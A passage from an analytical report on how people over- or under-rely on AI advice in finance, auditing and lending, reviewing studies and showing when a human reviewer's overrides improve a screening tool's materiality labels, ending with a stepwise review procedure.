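The second wave of the Canadian experiment shows how far people moved towards bad advice. A short questionnaire sorted them into growth, balanced and conservative investors, and the suggestion depended on the group. These are the average percentages in shares:

| Type of investor | Chosen without advice | Sound advice | Chosen after it | Unsound advice | Chosen after it |
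|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 57% | 80% | 63% | 15% | 50% |
| Balanced | 41% | 60% | 47% | 20% | 35% |
| Conservative | 35% | 20% | 28% | 75% | 45% |

A common way to measure this is the weight of advice:

weight = (share after advice − share without advice) / (advised share − share without advice).

A weight of 0 means that people ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. For conservative investors with unsound advice, the weight was (45 − 35) / (75 − 35), or 0.25. It was 0.17 for growth investors and 0.29 for balanced ones. The weights for sound advice were higher, from 0.26 to 0.47. People could tell the two apart to some extent, but they still gave bad advice some weight. (These weights compare group averages, and the sound advice comes from the earlier wave.)

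The table combines results for participants who received advice from a human adviser, an AI tool or a human who used an AI tool, so it does not by itself show automation bias. The main analysis, of 4,834 of the 7,771 participants, found that people deviated 8.9% less from the advice of a human who used an AI tool than from the advice of a human alone. The p-value was 0.037, above the 0.0125 threshold that the Ontario Securities Commission had set to allow for multiple comparisons, so this difference could be due to chance. The difference between the AI tool and the human was smaller still. Participants seem to have responded to the advice much as they might to any anchor, and not to automation in particular.

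About a tenth of the report's sample use AI for financial information. The report puts the figure at 29% of Canadians, but that is 29% of the third of the sample who had used an AI application in the past year. Over 90% of this tenth said they had acted on the output to at least a moderate extent. The survey didn't measure the quality of the output, so we can't tell whether they were right to do so.

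The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) summarises a newer experiment in which the AI had more influence. Researchers there asked 3,700 people to choose between two providers of a savings plan. Both providers' funds tracked the same fictional index, and each provider was cheaper on one of two fees, but for any given contribution one was cheaper overall. Participants earned more if they chose well. They decided alone or with a recommendation from a neutral chatbot, a bank's chatbot or a human adviser.

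Without advice, about 64% of participants chose the better provider. This rose to about 87% when the neutral chatbot recommended that provider and fell to about 34% when it recommended the worse one. So bad advice changed the choice of at least 47% of those who would have chosen correctly, and good advice corrected at least 64% of those who would have chosen wrongly. By the formula above, these participants would benefit from the chatbot if it was right more than 57% of the time.

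Both chatbots influenced people more than the human adviser did. Telling participants that the bank could profit from their choice didn't measurably reduce its chatbot's influence. Similarly, an analyst who knows that a vendor also advises the companies it rates may be influenced by its ratings as much as one who doesn't.

Competent people were vulnerable too. Among those who invested larger amounts, and who tended to know more about finance, over 87% chose correctly alone but fewer than half did with misleading AI advice. Even if good advice had made every one of them choose correctly, the chatbot would have had to be right at least 74% of the time to help this group on balance. (Participants chose the amounts themselves, so if the advice also affected how much they invested, the subgroups aren't strictly comparable.)

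The Canadian and German results may differ because choosing the cheaper provider has a right answer, while dividing savings between shares and bonds is partly a matter of taste. A chatbot can also be more persuasive than a screen that shows three percentages. Materiality assessment combines factual questions, such as how much water a plant withdraws, with questions that have no right answer, such as how much the burial ground matters.

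### Financial analysts with more to read

Studies of professional analysts using real tools are closer to the analyst's situation. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) examined what happened after the data vendor FactSet launched its AI platform, Mercury, in December 2023. Mercury lets analysts question FactSet's databases in ordinary language and produces charts and presentation material. Existing subscribers got it at no extra cost.

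The September 2026 version of the paper uses 46,853 report-firm pairs from January 2022 to October 2024. (One report can cover several firms.) They come from 413 teams of sell-side analysts at 21 brokerages. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares reports that cite FactSet with reports that don't:

effect = (change in FactSet reports after the launch) − (change in other reports over the same period).

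Subtracting the second change removes trends that affected everyone, such as the spread of ChatGPT. The researchers also controlled for differences between analysts and for year-to-year changes at each firm and brokerage. They used GPT-4o-mini to count the sources, topics and methods in each report. Two research assistants checked a sample of 198 passages and estimated the model's error rate at about 3% for sources, 11% for topics and 9% for methods.

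After the launch, FactSet reports drew on 26% more distinct sources than the comparison would predict. They covered 24% more topics and used 21% more analytical methods. They were also more likely to come out within three days of a company's earnings announcement. But the earnings forecasts that went with them became less accurate relative to those of other analysts covering the same firm. The measure is

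relative accuracy = (peers' median error − analyst's own error) / standard deviation of peers' errors.

The analyst's forecast accuracy score fell by 0.157. If peers' errors had a standard deviation of 10 cents a share, the forecast would be about 1.6 cents further off. The average forecast in the sample scored 0.435, which means it beat the median of the previous 90 days. The fall equals about a third of that lead, which is a meaningful but not disastrous loss.

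In the first version of the paper, Xue and colleagues reported that forecast errors rose by 59% and that reports used 40% more sources. Readers may come across these figures, but the researchers have since revised them. The 59% and the 0.157 are on different scales, so their sizes can't be compared directly. In the current version, the researchers state explicitly that AI does not reduce accuracy across the board.

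Xue and colleagues split the sample by three measures of analysts' workload: the number of firms an analyst followed, the size of the team, and whether the analyst revised forecasts for two or more firms on the same day. Accuracy fell for the busier half of each split, while the effect was largely insignificant for the other half. The FactSet reports also contained more conflicting signals about earnings after the launch, and reports with more of these signals had less accurate forecasts.

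### Limited attention or complacency?

Xue and colleagues attribute this to limited attention. Mercury made information easier to find, but analysts still had to verify it, decide what mattered and combine it into a forecast. To test this, they trained a random forest, a statistical model, to predict earnings from 66 inputs, including the signals in each report, the firm's accounts and recent forecasts. Its predictions were slightly better than the analysts' on average, and they did not get significantly worse for FactSet reports after the launch, even in the busy groups. If Mercury had filled the reports with false information, the model's predictions should have worsened too.

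The comparison is informative but not quite fair to the analysts, because the model learned from reports from before and after the launch and could learn how much weight to give the newer signals. An analyst in January 2024 had no such experience. The researchers acknowledge that the model may benefit from information about the future.

The results don't show complacency directly because the data don't record which answers analysts verified or which sources they opened. The data don't even record who used Mercury, only which reports cited FactSet, and analysts may cite FactSet for data unrelated to AI. Li and Yu's finding that analysts shifted towards companies with high ESG scores has a similar weakness.

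The workload results don't rule out complacency either. Accuracy would fall most on busy days if analysts had less attention to spare, but also if being busy made them quicker to stop checking a tool that is usually right.

Xue and colleagues test whether analysts rushed reports out without reviewing them. Accuracy fell no more for reports published within three days of earnings than for later ones, so they conclude that a lack of review didn't cause the decline. This is a weak test, since an analyst can publish an unreviewed report after two weeks as easily as after two days. Planting a few known errors in the tool's output and recording who opened the source would be a much stronger test.

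Other evidence suggests that AI can make analysts more accurate. *AI-powered Analysts* finds that analysts at brokerages with more AI forecast earnings more accurately, partly because AI reduces the effects of decision fatigue and optimism. Xue and colleagues also discuss a study of Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT, in which Bertomeu and others found that access to the tool improved accuracy. Xue and colleagues suggest that a general chatbot frees analysts' attention by taking over routine work, while Mercury takes up their attention by giving them more to read. This explanation is plausible but remains a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways.

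A tool that gives the analyst studying the beverage company only a "not material" label makes automation bias and complacency more likely, because she has so little to examine. One that returns forty passages about water with references may overload her instead, and she could miss the dry-basin plant with either tool.

### When people trust the tool too little

People can also give automated output too little weight, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The best-known evidence from auditing comes from *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022). Auditors in the study received evidence that contradicted a client's complex estimate. The evidence was the same for everyone, but some auditors were told it came from their firm's AI system and others that it came from a human specialist. Those who thought it came from the AI system proposed smaller adjustments to the client's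 estimate. The difference was larger when the client had used relatively objective inputs.

The experiment shows that auditors gave the AI system less weight than they gave a human specialist, but not that they gave it too little. If the system had a worse record than the specialist, they were right to discount it. And if auditors defer too much to human specialists, the lower weight they gave the AI system may have been closer to right. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so today's auditors, who have used much better tools, might react differently.

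Later experiments varied the conditions of the first one. In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, Ulla and Commerford tested whether reliance depends on how uncertain an estimate is and on whether the algorithm can learn. In their first experiment, auditors were more willing to rely on advice from learning algorithms, at least in some conditions. In its summary, Gies College of Business (2025) concludes that how a firm describes its system affects how much people rely on it. A vendor could presumably use such descriptions to make people trust its tool more than they should.

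Part of the resistance may be self-protection. Gies College of Business (2026) reports two experiments in which auditors who felt their AI skills were inadequate discounted good AI-based advice. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) carries a first-person account of what appears to be the same research. When auditors first thought about their weakest skills, they rated a specialist who relied heavily on AI as less competent, although the specialist's qualifications and conclusions were the same for everyone. The discounting disappeared when they first thought about their strongest skills. This is better evidence of a bias than the 2022 result, because an auditor's opinion of her own abilities has no bearing on whether the advice is right.

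Explanations also seem to affect how much people rely on advice. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, predicted that auditors would favour human specialists more when the explanations were less specific. In *On humans and AI*, by Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2026), people facing a financial reporting dilemma followed a model's advice when it came with an explanation, but seemed to discount it, and sometimes to react against it, when it didn't. Some analysts may therefore trust an unexplained label too little, and others too much.

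The evidence that investors discount AI-assisted work is less clear. The extra trading generated by FactSet reports was lower after the launch, by an amount equal to 21% of the sample average. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes a study of Seeking Alpha, a website where people publish investment articles. Trading volume rose by 15.6% in the minutes after a human-written article but only 8.0% after an AI-assisted one. However, the researchers also judged the AI-assisted articles less informative, and the FactSet reports had less accurate forecasts. It is appropriate for investors to rely less on worse information, so their weaker reaction does not by itself show an aversion to AI.

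What people say about AI is a poor guide to how they use it. In a survey by Christ and colleagues, cited by Xue and colleagues, 55% of professional analysts had concerns about accuracy or bias in AI output, and only 9% said AI improved their forecasts. An analyst with these concerns can still accept a "not material" label late in the day.

The contrast between the auditors and the savers in Bayreuth may be partly due to their different positions. The savers had no opposing advice, and many didn't know which provider was cheaper. The auditors already had the client's figure, and the AI system's output contradicted it. A sustainability analyst can be in either position. If she has no view on water, she may accept a wrong "not material" label too readily. If the company reports that water is well managed and the tool flags it as material, she may side with the company. She would miss the plant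 in the dry basin by trusting the tool too much in the first case or too little in the second.

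## When a human reviewer improves the result

Having analysts question output more may keep them from accepting wrong output too readily, but people who question more also reject more output that was right. Statistical rules have often predicted better than experts, so a reviewer who replaces a rule's answer with her own may add errors.

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl considered two ways of predicting whether, for example, a student would succeed, a prisoner would reoffend or a patient would respond to treatment. An expert could combine the facts about a person in their head, or a clerk could put them through a formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas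 people's judgements, including those about materiality, vary.

Newer evidence from lending supports Meehl. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in car lending, in which loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans underwritten by humans. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did much worse on risky and complex ones. This is evidence against the common advice to automate the easy cases and leave the hard ones to people. A case can be hard because it involves many facts, which a machine may well handle better.

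Meehl allowed for an exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the formula. It has no variable for broken legs because they are rare, but this one fact practically settles the question.

For the beverage company, a court order that stops pumping at the dry-basin plant would be a broken leg. If the order isn't in the tool's data, the analyst should override "not material", however accurate the tool usually is, because she can verify the order and it is close to decisive. If she overrides because of an impression, such as that the managers seem careless about water, she is relying on the kind of judgement at which the formula usually does better.

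### How good the reviewer has to be

Let p be the probability that the tool's output is right, r the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of right outputs that she spoils by overriding them. After her review,

accuracy = p × (1 − w) + (1 − p) × r.

This is higher than p only if she corrects more outputs than she spoils, so that (1 − p) × r > p × w. Rearranged, the condition is

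r / w > p / (1 − p).

A reviewer improves the result if the rate at which she corrects wrong outputs, divided by the rate at which she spoils right ones, is greater than the odds that the output was right before she looked at it. If the tool is right 80% of the time, this ratio has to be above 4. At 90% it has to be above 9, and at 99% above 99. A reviewer who improved last year's results may therefore make this year's worse if the tool has become more accurate, even if her own rates haven't changed.

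The ratio r/w is the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule for the reviewer's disagreement. Her overrides raise accuracy if the output is more likely to be wrong than right when she disagrees.

This also explains why rereading the same documents achieves so little. With the rates assumed earlier, the ratio was only 2 for the analyst who read the same annual report as the tool and 4.5 for the consultation at the mine, whereas it can be in the hundreds for a broken leg.

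When the two kinds of error have different costs, the condition becomes

r / w > p / (1 − p) × (cost of the error she creates / cost of the error she fixes).

### Reviewing the 1,000 pairs

In the example with 1,000 company-topic pairs, 100 of them material, the tool makes 90 false flags and misses 20 material topics. Suppose a reviewer corrects 70% of wrong outputs and wrongly changes 10% of correct ones, a ratio of 7. The table shows the results of reviewing different parts of the list. The weighted total counts a missed topic as nine times as bad as a false flag.

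| What she reviews | False flags | Missed topics | All errors | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 20 | 110 | 270 |
| The 170 flags | 27 | 28 | 55 | 279 |
| The 830 unflagged pairs | 171 | 6 | 177 | 225 |
| All 1,000 pairs | 108 | 14 | 122 | 234 |
| The 170 flags, complacently | 81 | 20.8 | 102 | 268 |

Reviewing the flags halves the number of errors but raises their total cost. The reviewer removes 63 of the 90 false flags and 8 of the 80 true ones. Each true flag she removes becomes a missed topic, which has a cost of 9 units, compared with 1 for a false flag, so the review saves 63 units and adds 72. She removes false flags at 7 times the rate of true ones (70% compared with 10%). To raise accuracy, that ratio only has to exceed the odds that a flag is right, which are 80 to 90, or 0.89. To lower the total cost, it has to exceed 9 times those odds, or 8.

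For the unflagged pairs, by contrast, her review lowers accuracy but improves the result. She finds 14 of the 20 missed topics, which saves 126 units, and wrongly adds 81 others, which costs 81 units, where one unit is the cost of a false flag. A firm that judged her by accuracy would tell her to stop. That might be the right decision if her time is expensive, since she opens 830 files for a net saving of 45 units.

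The complacent reviewer in the last row corrects only 10% of the false flags and spoils 1% of the true ones. Her ratio is 10, better than the diligent reviewer's 7, and the weighted damage is slightly lower with her review than without it. But she leaves about 102 of the 110 errors in place. The ratio determines whether a review helps, and how much it helps depends on how many errors the reviewer finds.

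A stricter rule for overrides can do better than either. If the reviewer goes through the unflagged pairs and overrides only when she finds something like the court order, she might correct 25% of the missed topics and spoil 0.5% of the correct labels. That means 5 corrections and about 4 mistakes, for a net saving of 41 units. The diligent reviewer saved 45 but needed 95 overrides and lowered accuracy.

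All these rates are invented, and using the same r and w for both parts of the list overstates the reviewer's performance. She may only need to open the cited document to reject a bad flag, but to find a missed topic she needs evidence that nobody has pointed her to.

Measured rates can be much worse. In Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones, a ratio of about 3. Rejecting answers at these rates would improve on a chatbot's accuracy only if the chatbot was right less than 74% of the time. The true threshold is lower, because some people who rejected a wrong answer then gave another wrong one.

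### What experiments find on average

The largest body of evidence comes from laboratory-style experiments, mostly using older tools, with participants such as doctors, students and online workers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper compares results across tasks using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation.

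People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Both results can hold because the AI was often better than the people. People improve when they use a system that is better than they are, but they also overrule it in some cases where it was right.

A lot depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better alone, adding a person made the result worse than leaving it alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the AI was equally accurate:

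| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the bird images, the AI was wrong 27% of the time and human review raised accuracy by 17 points, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. On the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

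It's hard to say which row a materiality assessment resembles, because nobody has compared analysts and tools against an agreed set of right answers. An analyst who has visited the mine is probably like the bird-watchers when she assesses affected communities, but she may be closer to the hotel guests when she looks for a pattern across 900 sustainability statements.

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as they would in most firms' reviews. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22) but far from statistically significant.

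An update covers generative AI, the kind of tool that now drafts materiality judgements. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, a preprint, again found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not measure the AI alone. Those experiments can show that analysts do better with a tool, but not whether adding an analyst improves on the tool's own results.

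AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for this update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an AI model from a different family check more. They call their own review a sanity check, so the exact figures need some caution. The results agree with those from 2024, which is reassuring because the two analyses share almost no studies.

The update also found better combined results when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. Those studies may differ from the rest in other ways, so the division may not have caused the improvement. Results vary widely between individual experiments in both analyses. An average of −0.35 is a good reason to test a review process before relying on it, but it doesn't predict how well a particular process will work.

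### Stock analysts as a source of information

*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) is the study people most often cite for human–machine teamwork in finance, but it has no human reviewer. Its model predicts stock returns from company disclosures, industry trends and economic data, and it beat most human analysts. Alpha Architect, an investment firm that summarised the version published in 2024, reports that the model won in 54.5% of predictions from 2001 to 2018. The analysts did better when institutional knowledge was crucial, for example at companies in financial distress or with many intangible assets.

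The researchers then added the analysts' forecasts to the model's inputs. According to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), the combined model beat 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts and outperformed the AI-only model in most years. Alpha Architect reports that the combined model avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI-only model's.

These results show that analysts have information the model lacks, but not that they should be able to overrule it, because the model set the weight given to each forecast. For the mine, the equivalent would be to write up the visit to the village and enter the notes into the tool. That works well for stock returns, where a model can be trained on thousands of past outcomes to set how much weight the analysts' forecasts get. Materiality assessments have few known outcomes to train on, so there would be little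 basis for a tool's estimate of how much the burial ground matters.

### Lenders who can adjust the score

In *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), people had the final say. The lenders were companies that sell to other businesses on credit, and they relied on a machine-generated score and recommended credit limit for each customer. The researchers randomly gave half of the lenders a slider for raising or lowering the limit and told them to use it to apply their expertise and private information.

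Lenders with the slider had larger falls in future credit risk and larger increases in future sales orders than those without it. The effects were stronger for borrowers without social media accounts and in competitive markets. In an earlier draft, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), *Machine + Man*, which covers 428 lenders, those with the slider had a 13% larger reduction in payment defaults. The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. For private companies with accounts, lenders without the slider did just as well.

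This fits the broken-leg argument. A supplier who visits a customer's warehouse every month may learn things that no database contains, and that knowledge adds more when the customer publishes little. By analogy, a sustainability analyst's overrides should be most valuable for companies with little public information, provided she has another source of information about them.

The experiment has some limits. It measured performance over only two months, and one of the researchers sat on the scoring company's advisory board. Lenders without the slider could also depart from the recommendation to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less, rather than human judgement with pure automation.

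Loan officers at a Chinese online lender did less well. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied small-business loans approved in 2024. An AI system recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then met the applicant for about 30 minutes and made the final decision. The officers improved on the AI's expected profit in 52% of cases, but on average they reduced it by about 0.5% of the amount lent. Their bad changes evidently cost more than their good ones earned, as with the reviewer who removed 63 false flags and 8 true ones.

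The officers added more value when they used information from outside the AI's data, such as whether the applicant's family would help with repayments. They added less when they had personal connections to the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working in the half hour before dinner. The comparison covers only approved loans, leaving out any bad loans that the AI recommended and the officers refused, so the true average may be better than −0.5%.

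The instructions a firm gives its reviewers can also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. In the Spanish stock-picking test, by contrast, supervision raised returns without making the models better at distinguishing winning stocks from losing ones.

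### Bankers with the final say

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied AI advice that passed through a human reviewer before reaching the people who used it. They worked with a large German savings bank that was considering offering customers a new investment, personal loans from an online lending platform. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. It was right for 73% of the loans held back for testing.

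In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans from a set of 24. They saw the same seven facts about each loan that the AI received, such as the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan. Each banker rated the risk and recommended investing or not, then saw the AI's risk rating and gave a final answer. The bankers each received ten euros for every correct recommendation among two picked at random.

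The 27 bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time and were 3 percentage points less accurate on average. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers' involvement didn't compromise the quality of the advice. That conclusion fits the test result, but a sample this small can't rule out a meaningful loss. The p-value implies a 95% interval from about 8 points worse to 2 points better.

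The same figures allow a rough estimate of r and w. With only two possible recommendations, every disagreement with the AI either corrects a mistake or creates one. If the bankers disagreed with the AI on 30% of loans and were 3 points less accurate than it overall, they corrected a mistake on about 13.5% of loans and created one on about 16.5%. If the AI was right on 70% of these loans, as it was on the ten that the bank's customers later saw, then the bankers corrected about 45% of its mistakes (r) and overturned about 24% of its correct answers (w). The ratio of r to w was then about 1.9, below the 2.3 they needed to match the AI's accuracy.

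This result shouldn't be too surprising, because the bankers never met the borrowers and had no information that the AI lacked. They saw only the AI's risk rating, not its recommendation, so they weren't overriding it in the usual sense. A sustainability analyst who reviews a label using only the documents behind it is in much the same position.

In the second stage, the researchers recruited customers at two branches in October and November 2021 and analysed the answers of 130. Each customer had 100 euros to invest in each of ten loans and made each decision before and after receiving advice. At least 10% of participants would be paid according to one of their decisions, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned customers to be told that the advice came from an AI, from a banker working with an AI, or from a banker. The last two groups both received the joint advice, but the researchers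 did not mention the AI to the "banker" group.

Customers followed joint advice from a banker and the AI 15.5 percentage points more often than advice from the AI alone, after controlling for the loan, the advice and their initial decisions. On the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, customers followed the joint advice 79% of the time and the AI advice 68% of the time, without adjusting for those controls. The gap was larger for riskier loans, at 21 points. Customers who thought the joint advice came from a banker alone followed it about as often as those who knew about the AI.

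Following the advice more often led to higher payoffs. Yang and colleagues estimate that final payoffs were about 45% higher with joint advice. The estimate uses the logarithm of the payoff plus one, which a few total losses can affect greatly, so it doesn't mean the average customer ended up with 45% more money. Both sets of advice were right on seven of the ten loans, so customers had good reason to follow either.

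### Accuracy or persuasion

The bankers' involvement didn't measurably improve the advice, but it did make customers more willing to take it. Perhaps customers expected a banker and an AI together to be more accurate. Yang and colleagues tested this in a 2024 online experiment, with 87 German-speaking participants in the analysis. Everyone received the same advice and was told that it was right about 70% of the time. Those who thought a banker was involved followed it 71% of the time, and the others 65%. After controls, the difference was 7 points.

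Participants' expectations about accuracy didn't explain the difference. Emotional trust, roughly how comfortable they felt relying on the adviser, explained part of it for people who were unsure of their own decisions. The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak because the sample was small and the researchers dropped survey items that didn't fit together well. The evidence that a human adviser makes the same advice more persuasive is stronger, since the effect appeared both at the bank and online.

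A materiality label marked "reviewed by our analyst" may persuade a portfolio manager in the same way. Whether that helps depends on how good the label is compared with what the manager would have decided without it. If a name on the label makes an extra share d of managers follow it, their average accuracy changes by about

d × (accuracy of the label − accuracy of the managers without it).

Suppose managers would be right about water 75% of the time on their own, and the name makes another 15.5% of them follow the label. For a telecoms company, where the invented tool's "not material" label is right 98% of the time, their accuracy rises by about 3.6 points. For the beverage company, where the same label is right 63% of the time, it falls by about 1.9 points. (This assumes that the managers whom the name persuades are no better or worse than the rest.)

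The analyst can turn that loss into a gain if her review makes the label more accurate than the managers' own judgement. But the managers would probably trust a label with her name on it about equally whether she removed 63 of the 90 false flags or only 9.

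## How to review a screening output

A portfolio manager who sees an analyst's name on a label can't tell whether she spent an hour on it or ten seconds. The procedure below has six steps, and each leaves a written trace that someone else can check. It takes about 45 minutes per topic. (The times are guesses, which a firm should replace with its own.)

| Step | Minutes | Error it guards against |
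|---|---|---|
| Write down a provisional judgement before seeing the output | 5 | Anchoring on the output |
| Open the passages behind the output | 10 | Misread, invented or outdated facts |
| Consult one source the tool did not use | 20 | Omissions that mislead both the tool and the reviewer |
| Decide | 3 | Giving in to the tool without new evidence |
| Write the reason | 5 | A conclusion that nobody can challenge |
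| Log the result, including any override | 2 | Repeated mistakes that nobody notices |

Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence on sustainability analysts. The evidence for the separate steps comes mostly from studies of online workers and doctors, and it is much better for some steps than for others.

### A judgement before the score

Suppose the analyst reassesses the beverage company with the tool's label hidden. She knows that one of its ten plants is in a dry basin and that most consumer staples companies judge water material. She writes "probably material, 70%, medium confidence" and adds that a survey showing plenty of groundwater at that plant would change her mind. Then she uncovers the label, which is "not material".

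The reviewer hides the screen's label first because even experts find it hard to ignore a suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Part of each gap may reflect the benefit of correct suggestions rather than the harm of wrong ones.

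Making people commit to a view before they see advice is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick, automatic decisions. Doctors already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They asked 199 online participants to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictured meals. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

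| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped a lot when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the figures, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, so forcing also seems to have made people reject some good advice. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is better than waiting 30 seconds. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

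Later tests found more limits to the benefit of judging a case before seeing an AI's assessment. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants from witness statements. In one case, the AI's assessment contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who judged before seeing it, 66% got the case right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards. But when the first group then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it, only 43% gave the right answer, not significantly better than the other group's 34% at the same step. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases gave a similar result.

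*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a psychiatry study of 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about patients' risk of violence. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) tested forcing with a language model that drafted answers to personnel questions. Forcing improved the 34 participants' texts overall but didn't significantly reduce the damage from hallucinations. Participants often wrote a correct answer and then added the model's answer, even when the two conflicted. An analyst would do the same if she wrote that water was material and then pasted the tool's reassuring paragraph about water underneath.

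So writing down a first judgement may not protect the final one. The better reason to do it is that the analyst or a colleague can later see that she changed her mind and ask what evidence changed it. Her confidence is worth recording too. In an exploratory analysis of 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the odds of adopting the AI's answer were 0.58 times as high for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. If someone with a confidence of 3 had a 50% chance of switching, the chance would be about 37% at 4. A very confident analyst who switches is therefore unusual, and her file is worth reviewing again.

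### The passages behind the output

The tool cites three passages to support its conclusion of "not material": the company's water policy, its total water withdrawals and a target for 2030. The analyst opens all three and finds that the tool has quoted them correctly, but that none mentions an individual plant.

She needs to open them because an explanation on the screen can make a wrong output more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 American adults answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI. The AI's texts came from GPT-4o, and half of its answers were wrong. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

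| What came with the answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

People often agreed with wrong answers partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, and people followed right answers more often than wrong ones only when the answers came with sources. Yet people opened a source only about a quarter of the time. They were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve wrong explanations did.

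Explanations can reduce reliance on wrong output when checking them is much easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five maze studies with 731 participants. An AI suggested an exit, and some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In the largest mazes, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong exits than those who saw only the suggestion. Highlighting made no clear difference in the easy and medium mazes. Written directions ("left, left, up") worked less well than highlighting and no better than no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer paid more.

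An analyst can check a reference to one row of a table on a particular page in a minute, much like a highlighted route through a maze. Three fluent paragraphs about responsible water management are harder to check, like written directions through the maze. But if the tool never had data on the dry-basin plant, its explanation contains no visible error comparable to a route blocked by a wall. The analyst notices the omission because she wrote down the plant before she saw the label.

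### A source the tool did not use

The analyst then searches the regional permit register, which the tool didn't have, and finds that the authority cut the plant's pumping allowance in April. If such cuts are ten times (an invented figure) as common where water is material as where it isn't, the probability that water is material rises from 37% to 85%.

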